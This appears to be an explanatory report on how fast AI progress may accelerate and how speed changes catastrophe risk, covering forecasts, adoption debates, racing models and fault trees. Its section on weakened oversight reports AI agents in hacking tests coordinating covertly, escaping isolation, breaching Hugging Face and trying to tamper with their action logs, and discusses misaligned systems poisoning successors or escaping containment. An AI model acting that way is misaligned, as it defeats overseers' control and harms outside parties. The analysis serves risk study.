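Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved much earlier in a year. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance that a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029. It would be reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In November all the group's forecasters said the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027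 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

The results of METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic had prompted the revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Because speedups multiply, this means AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, or between 1.2 and 2.4 across METR's range. Anthropic had said in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

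The estimate is important but hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's judgement also applies mainly to easily measured tasks, on which AI has improved most. Self-reports can badly mislead forecasters too. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's progress only doubled. Putting that 12 into the uplift formula would place the Automated Coder four months away.

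A doubled pace also does not prove that progress will keep accelerating. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that these would change the overall conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. A forecast for 2027 now deserves to be taken seriously, but it rests on about a year of faster progress at one company.

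### Jumps and steady trends

A forecaster could correctly predict when advanced AI will arrive and still be wrong about what happens before then. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with around 3 per cent today, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has experienced. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought developers would build slightly worse systems before the most powerful ones, and people would already be using them.

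The test can miss gradual progress that stays inside a company. If a developer improves its systems steadily for two years but releases none of them, world output may hardly change until the release. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Christiano was forecasting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calling for a pause. Someone who expects continuous progress can still expect very little time before advanced AI arrives.

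Technological progress sometimes jumps. In 2020 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which one event brought many years of progress at once. They found ten that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, brought thousands of years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. These cases show that a technology can jump after a long record of smooth progress, but not how often a typical technology does, because AI Impacts had gone looking for suspected jumps.

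Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of the trend by the same measure. Given METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, it could have been anywhere from three months behind to a year ahead. These data are too uncertain to reveal a jump of a few months, and all of these values are far below a century.

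The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it is less affected by the limits of any one set of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the index's method, found that estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. These results show no sign of a single large break in the trend since 2023.

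Linear progress on this index can still mean rapid change in the world, so whether progress looks gradual depends partly on the measure used. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, though capability was not the only cause.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. This is a change in slope rather than a one-time jump, so the company's lead over its old trend grows for as long as the faster rate lasts, reaching about 11 months after a year.

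Mowshowitz points out that people who could see only the released models' scores could reasonably explain them as a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that much less plausible than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The two explanations imply very different dates for advanced AI, since a one-off jump shortens the wait once, while a faster rate shortens it further every year. Nobody outside Anthropic could have told the two explanations apart until METR's report.

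### How gradual progress can become dangerous suddenly

A dangerous ability can appear quickly even when nothing underneath it jumps. Suppose an attack on a computer network has 1,000 steps, and a single mistake ends it. If an AI agent succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the attack with probability p^1000:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
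| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |

An evaluator who tested the steps separately would see reliability rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks like a small improvement. Over the same period, the complete attack would go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than a third of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the change would be less extreme, but long tasks generally become possible over a fairly narrow range of per-step reliability.

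The same thing happens when a task needs several different abilities. An AI system might know how to make a pathogen and how to order the materials, but be unable to fix a failed experiment. It poses little danger until it learns the missing skill, and then all its earlier knowledge becomes useful at once. Tests that average over many skills will show only a slight gain when this happens. Evaluators can get earlier warning by testing the parts of a dangerous task separately and estimating how close the system is to being good enough at each.

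Evaluators also need access to the models while there is still time to act. METR says a horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it had not measured several recent models when it last updated its page before November. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, a new model is ready every month or two, so evaluators who spend two weeks on each have only a few weeks to understand a worrying result before the next model is ready.

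## How fast laboratory capability turns into power in the world

A newly trained model can do nothing outside the company that trained it until someone uses it or it escapes. It may score well on tests of hacking, planning and biology, but it starts with no money, no machinery and nobody who follows its advice. Arguments about takeover and seizure of power therefore need a further step, in which ability on a company's servers becomes control over armies, factories or governments. People disagree about whether this would take months or decades.

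### Acceleration in research alone

How fast laboratory capability turns into power in the world depends partly on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI research speeds up while ability at messy, hard-to-check work lags behind. This can happen because better algorithms raise both narrow and broad ability, but only narrow ability feeds back into research.

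Research accelerates if one per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes the yearly gain in efficiency more than one per cent larger. Call that percentage E, counting both the direct effect and the effect of having better AI researchers. Broad ability accelerates only if

E + s > 1

where s is the percentage by which broad ability's response to efficiency changes when efficiency rises by one per cent. It is negative if each gain in efficiency does less for broad ability than the one before.

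Suppose E is 1.3, so each doubling of efficiency makes research progress about 23 per cent faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Suppose also that each doubling improves AI's ability to manage a building site by 30 per cent less than the previous doubling did, because nobody has collected the data AI would need to learn from. The rate of progress in site management is then multiplied by 1.23 × 0.7 ≈ 0.86 with each doubling. After ten doublings, AI research moves eight times as fast as it did at the start, but AI gets better at managing building sites less than a quarter as fast.

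Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Their best guess for s is close to zero when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that index is based on benchmark scores, which provide little information about construction work.

They also admit that the sharp division is a simplification. The narrow side would probably include much of mathematics and programming, which matter to the economy. A system searching for better benchmark scores might also discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, which could let broad ability catch up quickly.

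### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, even if AI methods improve very fast. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, so they expect profound effects.

Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters try it, and then organisations, habits and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because the big savings came from redesigning the whole factory, which took decades.

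Adoption has been slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason. A tool for detecting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because their makers could expand each round of trials only as far as was safe.

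For everyday work, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes having access to AI from using it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The newsletter of the same name adds that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. AI also tends to speed up steps that weren't holding anyone back, because earlier technology had already made them fast. In law, faster work on both sides can simply escalate the dispute.

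They argue that self-improving AI would not change their conclusion much, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. For example, projects that used a self-improved model would still need the same planning permission. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but in September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. That judgement looks weaker now that METR has estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled.

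### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project published a reply in 2025 that disputes six of the essay's theses.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that advanced AI will spread slowly. The Project answers that they look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also thinks that the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Project accepts that industry faces more barriers, since it may need robots and rebuilt factories.

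Narayanan and Kapoor instead cite an American Medical Association survey. About 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The two figures describe the same profession at roughly the same time, so this disagreement is empirical. Researchers could largely settle it by recording what doctors ask and what they do with the answers.

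Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progress has strict speed limits because they expect AI to need slow and sometimes risky experience in the real world, as self-driving cars did. The Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the limit comes from how inefficiently today's systems learn, which could improve. Developers could test whether each generation of models needs less practice to master an unfamiliar task outside the laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the dispute from Second Thoughts, argues that a central difference between the two sides is whether a company could develop superintelligence in isolation or would have to learn from widespread use. If widespread use is necessary, slow adoption would also slow the growth of capability.

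**Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.** Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no single scale and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. The Project compares this to denying that a jumbo jet is larger than a person because size can mean height, weight or volume. Narayanan and Kapoor also make two predictions that trials could refute. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Project sees no reason why the best human performance so far should be the limit. Its own account at least assumes that their prediction about persuasion is wrong, because it expects superintelligent systems to overcome slow bureaucracies by influencing them.

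**People can control AI without aligning it.** Narayanan and Kapoor want to audit and monitor AI systems, give them only the access they need, and strengthen likely targets of attack. Email filters, for example, do more against phishing than restrictions on what a model may write. The Project agrees that this works for systems near human level. For much more capable ones, it compares the problem to defending against a foreign intelligence service, where an agency needs good passwords but also has to know whether its own staff are loyal. Experiments can measure how often monitors catch today's models misbehaving, but not how well the same monitors would work against a superintelligence.

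**Speculative risks deserve less weight.** The essay calls a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero, like the risk from an asteroid whose path astronomers haven't yet determined. It gives nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but the Project points out that forecasters disagree about that too. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. The Project adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a pandemic as resting on unproven assumptions. More data on AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to act under uncertainty. The Project is right that not knowing whether a risk is zero is a poor reason to treat it as zero, though it acknowledges that the essay never explicitly recommends doing so.

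The essay declines to consider risks beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today. The Project guesses from its historical analogy that this means putting those risks off for 50 to 100 years, and replies that people now wish earlier generations had used antibiotics more sparingly. The disagreement is mostly about priorities, and it is fairly small in practice because Narayanan and Kapoor already want institutions that can cope with surprises.

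Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, because they felt that the reply mostly talked past them.

### What firms report in 2026

So far, ordinary firms look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives about AI. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

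Executives may not notice all of AI's effects. An employee who finishes a report early with ChatGPT might not tell anyone, and the firm's output stays the same if the employee spends the saved time on something other than work. Some of the benefit also goes to users without appearing in output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) ran experiments asking people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users is substantially larger than AI companies' revenue. This is good evidence that people find AI useful, but not that it gives anyone more power.

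AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which fits the AI Futures Project's view better. The companies are also the fastest adopters of their own models. Anthropic can use its latest model without waiting for regulators or reluctant customers, yet METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress only about doubled, while its engineers' code output grew far more. Much of the extra code did not lead to faster progress, even with very few barriers to adoption. For risk, however, a doubled pace at one leading developer may matter more than a 1.4 per cent rise in productivity everywhere else.

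### When output pays for more compute

Slow adoption would also weaken an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI raises output, higher output pays for more chips and data, and these produce more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of this idea to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). In an ordinary economy, firms can add machines faster than workers, but each extra machine adds less when there are too few people to use it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that these diminishing returns to capital allow steady growth but not explosive growth. If machines can do all the work, the returns no longer diminish. Output is then

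Y = AK

where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share i of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = iA − δ

With A at 0.4, i at 0.3 and δ at 0.05, the stock grows by 7 per cent a year. If better technology doubles A, growth rises to 19 per cent, and another doubling takes it to 43 per cent. Growth speeds up as long as technology keeps improving. If machines also do the research, A rises with output, and under some conditions output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Aghion and colleagues also found that growth can stay steady while automation spreads to nearly every task, if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to speed up.

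Davidson and colleagues combine this loop with the feedback between fields of research. When Cunningham and colleagues add the loop to their model, the condition for acceleration includes five more elasticities than in their basic model. They note that output in this model can mean a whole economy's output or one AI company's revenue, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

Take one part of the loop, in which capability pays for training compute. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e. Multiplying the two responses gives

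(ln 10 / 15) × 6.5 ≈ 1.0

so one per cent more training compute goes with about one per cent more revenue. If companies spend a constant share of revenue on compute, this part of the loop is close to strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own. For the whole economy, executives expect AI to add 0.8 per cent to output over three years. If the index rises by 45 points in that time, the same calculation gives about 0.001.

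The company figure is probably too high because it includes all the growth in revenue as if better models had caused it, when some came from better products and from customers learning to use them. Cunningham and colleagues also note that these companies fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with revenue, so the loop could weaken suddenly if investors lost confidence.

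Rapid revenue growth also can't continue indefinitely while the rest of the economy barely grows. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that tripled every year would overtake current world output, roughly $120 trillion, in a little over seven years. Long before then, either the company would have to make the economy grow much faster or its customers would run out of money to spend.

### The industrial explosion

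MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would make the economy grow much faster. Their argument starts with research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. The total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once the two totals are of similar size, AI would drive most of the growth in research effort, which would then rise far faster than it does now. They therefore expect a century of progress in a few years. Mathematics and computational biology would speed up most, but drug development would still have to wait for trials.

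They think explosive industrial growth would probably follow. Today, a country that wants twice as many factories also needs more people to build and run them, and a workforce takes decades to double. AI-controlled robots could build more robots, as well as the mines, power stations and factories those robots need. The workforce would then grow as fast as industry could make robots.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades. At that rate, output grows a thousandfold in ten years. The estimate is useful for judging what an automated economy could do, but it is much less informative about how long it would take to build one, because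 the tables record inputs such as the steel a factory needs and don't cover how long engineers take to build a robot with reliable hands.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, then factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss a case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources impose. The first phase could begin without any advance in robotics, since an AI system that can talk a novice through a repair can already affect the physical world through that person.

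Physical feedback loops are slower than software ones but may be more likely to accelerate progress. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 per cent chance that feedback in software alone could sustain accelerating progress, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. This order makes sense because building a second factory for the same chip doesn't require a new idea. The chance that at least one loop is strong enough would be about 96 per cent if the three judgements were independent, but they all depend on how well AI can replace people.

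Local people can also block construction. According to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Despite this opposition, worldwide AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. But doubling all industry every year would affect far more neighbours than data centres do.

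### Risks that do not wait for adoption

Both sides in this debate think institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives people time to shape AI's effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as a danger, because speeding up technology has much the same effect as slowing down the people who must respond to it. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. One of their examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's meeting on the first Covid vaccine, which was held almost a month after the trial results came out. The rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such a meeting, even if AI makes research ten times faster.

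Which view is right depends on who has to adopt AI before the harm can happen.

| Route to harm | Who has to adopt AI | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence | Most employers and governments | Delays it considerably |
| Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI | One state | Delays it, unless leaders order rapid adoption |
| Biological attack | The attacker, who also needs materials and laboratory work | Little effect on the attacker; slows defences that use AI |
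| Cyber attack | The attacker | Little effect on the attacker; slows defences that use AI |
| Takeover or power seizure that starts inside a developer | The developer | Little effect until it needs outside people or machines |

Cyberattacks are the clearest exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The attacker doesn't need the victim's consent, and the victim's computers are already online. Several hacking incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, while nine in ten executives reported that year that AI had had no effect on their firms. An attack can bring in money or secrets within hours. Turning money or secrets into lasting control of a country is much harder, because the government can disconnect machines, freeze accounts and send police.

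A developer can also use its best model internally long before anyone else adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but automated research makes this distinction hard to maintain. A company that runs thousands of automated researchers with access to its code and computers has deployed them, even if it has no customers for them yet. The usual constraints on adoption, such as regulatory approval and buyers' caution, hardly apply to this internal use.

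A developer's AI systems would still need to affect the outside world at some point. A takeover might require hired workers, hacked machines or officials who believe what an AI tells them, and each would give outsiders a chance to notice. The earlier stage would be harder to notice, since surveys of adoption by ordinary firms don't cover what a developer does internally. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to prioritize finding out how far frontier companies have automated their own research.

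## How the speed of progress changes the risk of catastrophe

If AI systems take over the research inside a leading developer, progress could speed up long before most of the world has adopted AI. Chan and colleagues expect this to raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. Threats could arrive faster than society can adapt to them, people could lose oversight of the systems, and one actor could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. The risk rises when some things speed up and others don't. If everything happened ten times faster, including the work of regulators and vaccine factories, the world would be about as safe as before.

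### Threats that arrive before defences

Faster progress makes new weapons more dangerous only if it helps attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in hacking, since both are largely digital, though defenders could still fall behind if their organisations make decisions slowly. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine.

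In an example with invented numbers, an attacker needs 24 months to develop a new pathogen. Defenders who start at the same time need 12 months to design a vaccine and nine to make and distribute it, so they finish three months before the attacker. If AI makes pathogen development and vaccine design ten times faster but leaves manufacturing and distribution unchanged, the attacker needs 2.4 months and the defenders need 10.2, which leaves people unprotected for almost eight months. Cutting manufacturing and distribution to one month would put the defenders narrowly ahead again, but a country would have to build that capacity before the acceleration began.

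The risk of catastrophe also depends on the order of discoveries. Chan and colleagues point out that developers might build models with dangerous biological abilities before they have adequate safeguards against misuse.

They also give reasons to doubt that threats would multiply so quickly. AI might surpass people at hacking and mathematics long before it surpassed them at everything else, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. These delays would hold back a new kind of weapon much more than malicious software. AI could also help society adapt faster. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions and, more speculatively, mention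 devices that connect brains to computers and let people think faster.

### Research with fewer people watching

Automation weakens oversight at least as much as speed does. As AI takes over more of the research, people have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may lose the expertise they would need to fix them. This would happen even in a fully automated laboratory that progressed no faster than today's. A faster pace makes it worse by leaving less time to examine each system before a company uses it to help develop the next one. If a company trains a new model every month instead of every six months and keeps the same number of reviewers, they have a sixth as much time for each model.

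For this to end in a loss of control, some system also has to be misaligned, and the problem has to outlast people's attempts to correct it. Chan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, or it could escape containment and act elsewhere. Ord also worries that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system. This risk is unusual in software development, where a bad program doesn't usually write its own replacement.

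Containment has already failed at least once. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents through tests of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but according to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, and that some will try to hide it.

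Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. As far as anyone knows, most of these incidents did no real-world harm. They are the kind of warning that Garfinkel expected gradual progress to produce, but faster progress makes them harder to use. If an investigation takes three months, developers who release a new model every six months can apply what they learn to the next one, but developers who release one every month will have built three more before the investigation ends.

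The main reason for doubt here is that AI could also help with safety research and oversight. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

### When a three-month lead becomes large

Courts, rival companies and foreign armies can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor can't vastly outperform them. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in capability into a decisive one. Whether this happens depends partly on how the rate of progress changes over time.

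Take two developers on the same curve, with the follower three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's advantage is always

2^(3/6) ≈ 1.41

so the leader stays about 41 per cent ahead, however long the race lasts.

Now let capability follow 1/(time left), where the time left is the time until a vertical asymptote. This is the curve that Ord gives for dA/dt = A². If the leader has m months left, the follower has m + 3, and the ratio of their capabilities is

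(m + 3) / m

A year before the leader reaches the asymptote, the ratio is 15/12 = 1.25. A month before, it is 4. The leader on this curve starts that year less far ahead than the leader on the exponential, and has the larger advantage only in about the last seven months.

The last column of the table uses Chan and colleagues' estimates for AI research, in which λ − β is 0.39. Efficiency then follows 1/(time left)^2.56, because 1/0.39 ≈ 2.56.

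| Leader's time to the asymptote | Doubling every six months (no asymptote) | 1/(time left) | 1/(time left)^2.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 1 month | 1.41 | 4 | 35 |

Any real process would probably depart from these curves before capability became infinite, since that would require generation times to shrink towards zero. But a lead can also become large without an asymptote. If steady progress becomes ten times faster, so that capability doubles every 0.6 months, a developer with a three-month lead is five doublings ahead and has 32 times the capability.

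These ratios don't yet amount to a decisive strategic advantage, because their meaning depends on the unit. Ord gives the example of chess, where one measure of strength uses the odds that one player beats another as the ratio between them. On that measure, a fourfold advantage means winning four games out of five, which is a clear lead but not domination. The usual chess rating is the logarithm of this measure, so the same advantage is a fixed number of points. If capability means algorithmic efficiency, a fourfold advantage lets the leader run four times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and a rival with four times as many chips can match that.

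The leader also has to turn its advantage into power while it lasts. A company that is four times ahead one month before a supposed asymptote has very little time to build drones or win over an army. It could act faster in cyberspace, which Chan and colleagues give as an example of where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But a country that has lost control of its networks may still have nuclear weapons. So whether a lead is decisive depends on what opponents can do, which the ratio between two AI systems' capabilities doesn't measure.

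Chan and colleagues see two developments that could preserve the balance. Capabilities might spread to other actors, and AI might help most in areas where defence has the advantage. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by four months. That lag is reassuring at today's pace, but if progress speeds up tenfold, a four-month lag would leave open models far behind. The lag could also grow, since a developer might stop releasing its best models during an explosion.

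An explosion could also cause harm without giving anyone a decisive lead. If a government believes that a rival is about to gain such a lead, it may threaten or attack the rival first. This danger depends on what governments believe about the speed of progress, so it could arise even if the explosion would have fizzled out.

### A model of racing developers

The value of being first could also lead developers to take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this concern into a small game. There are n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

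c − s

wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is low, a less skilled team can win by taking more risk.

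Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if this is above 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for some sample values, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
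|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Fewer teams, less enmity and a greater role for skill all reduce the risk in these examples. Surprisingly, information about how the teams compare increases it. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. This is a possible objection to proposals that companies should report how fast their AI is improving. But companies could report only to a regulator, without informing competitors, and the game doesn't include a regulator who could use the information to enforce precautions.

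The model contains no time and no growth in capability, so it doesn't directly show whether an intelligence explosion raises the risk, and the effect could go either way. In a fast takeoff, a developer that spends a month on safety tests loses more of its position, which resembles a low μ and encourages corner-cutting. But if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. An explosion that widened the lead could therefore make an accident less likely while making it easier for the leader to seize power.

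The model can't yet be applied to today's companies because no one has estimated their enmity or how much speed they gain by giving up safety. Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications, including that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that all teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to one another over time. Safety in the model also does nothing but slow teams down, and research can't reduce how much speed they lose to it.

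### Fault trees and maps of the argument

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to an accident. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate humanity. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

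1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build an AI capable of starting the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of them is enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum added interventions to the diagram, such as review boards for risky research and AI systems that stop other AI systems from gaining a decisive advantage. They gave no probabilities because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith's definition is stricter, since he thinks permanent disempowerment would very probably be a catastrophe.

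The tree treats takeoff as something that either happens or doesn't, and so leaves out its speed. This omission would matter to anyone who filled in the numbers, because speed could affect several conditions at once. As an illustration, put the chance of an explosion at 50 per cent. If there is one, containment fails with a probability of 80 per cent, and so do attempts to make the goals safe. Otherwise each fails with a probability of 20 per cent. Averaged over both cases, each failure has a probability of 50 per cent, so an analyst who treated them as independent would put the chance of both at 25 per cent. The correct figure is

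0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

even if the two failures are independent within each case. With more conditions, the error gets larger.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a wider map of the debate, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main points of disagreement. The map links hypotheses about how AI might reach human level, how fast takeoff would be, what goals training might produce, and how much particular kinds of safety research would help. Someone who changes their mind about takeoff speed can follow the links to see which other beliefs to reconsider.

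The first version of the project's software can take probability estimates, but the map doesn't supply them. The plan was to ask experts for the numbers at a later stage. Until then, the main result is a clear account of the structure of the disagreement. This is useful when two people give the same overall risk for incompatible reasons, but it can't determine how much an intelligence explosion would add to that risk.

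By 2026 risk modellers had more data on AI but still faced most of these problems. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about misuse and some kinds of loss of control. They found that most current models assume their parameters are independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these connections takes a lot of data because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

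Most of these models are also static. They describe one likely attack against defenders who don't change their behaviour, so they fit poorly when both sides get new AI systems every few months. Bayesian networks, one of the main methods, can represent how probabilities depend on each other but not feedback loops, unless the modeller adds something like a separate copy of each variable for every period. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop, so standard Bayesian networks leave out the process that matters most here.

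Jackson and colleagues also report that small changes in uncertain inputs can change the results a lot. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by measuring in trials how much AI helps beginners with hacking. The workshop participants also favoured using several models with different assumptions. Two models might disagree completely about expected damage but rank safeguards the same way, which may be enough to choose between the safeguards.

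### Growth that reduces risk and growth that isn't worth it

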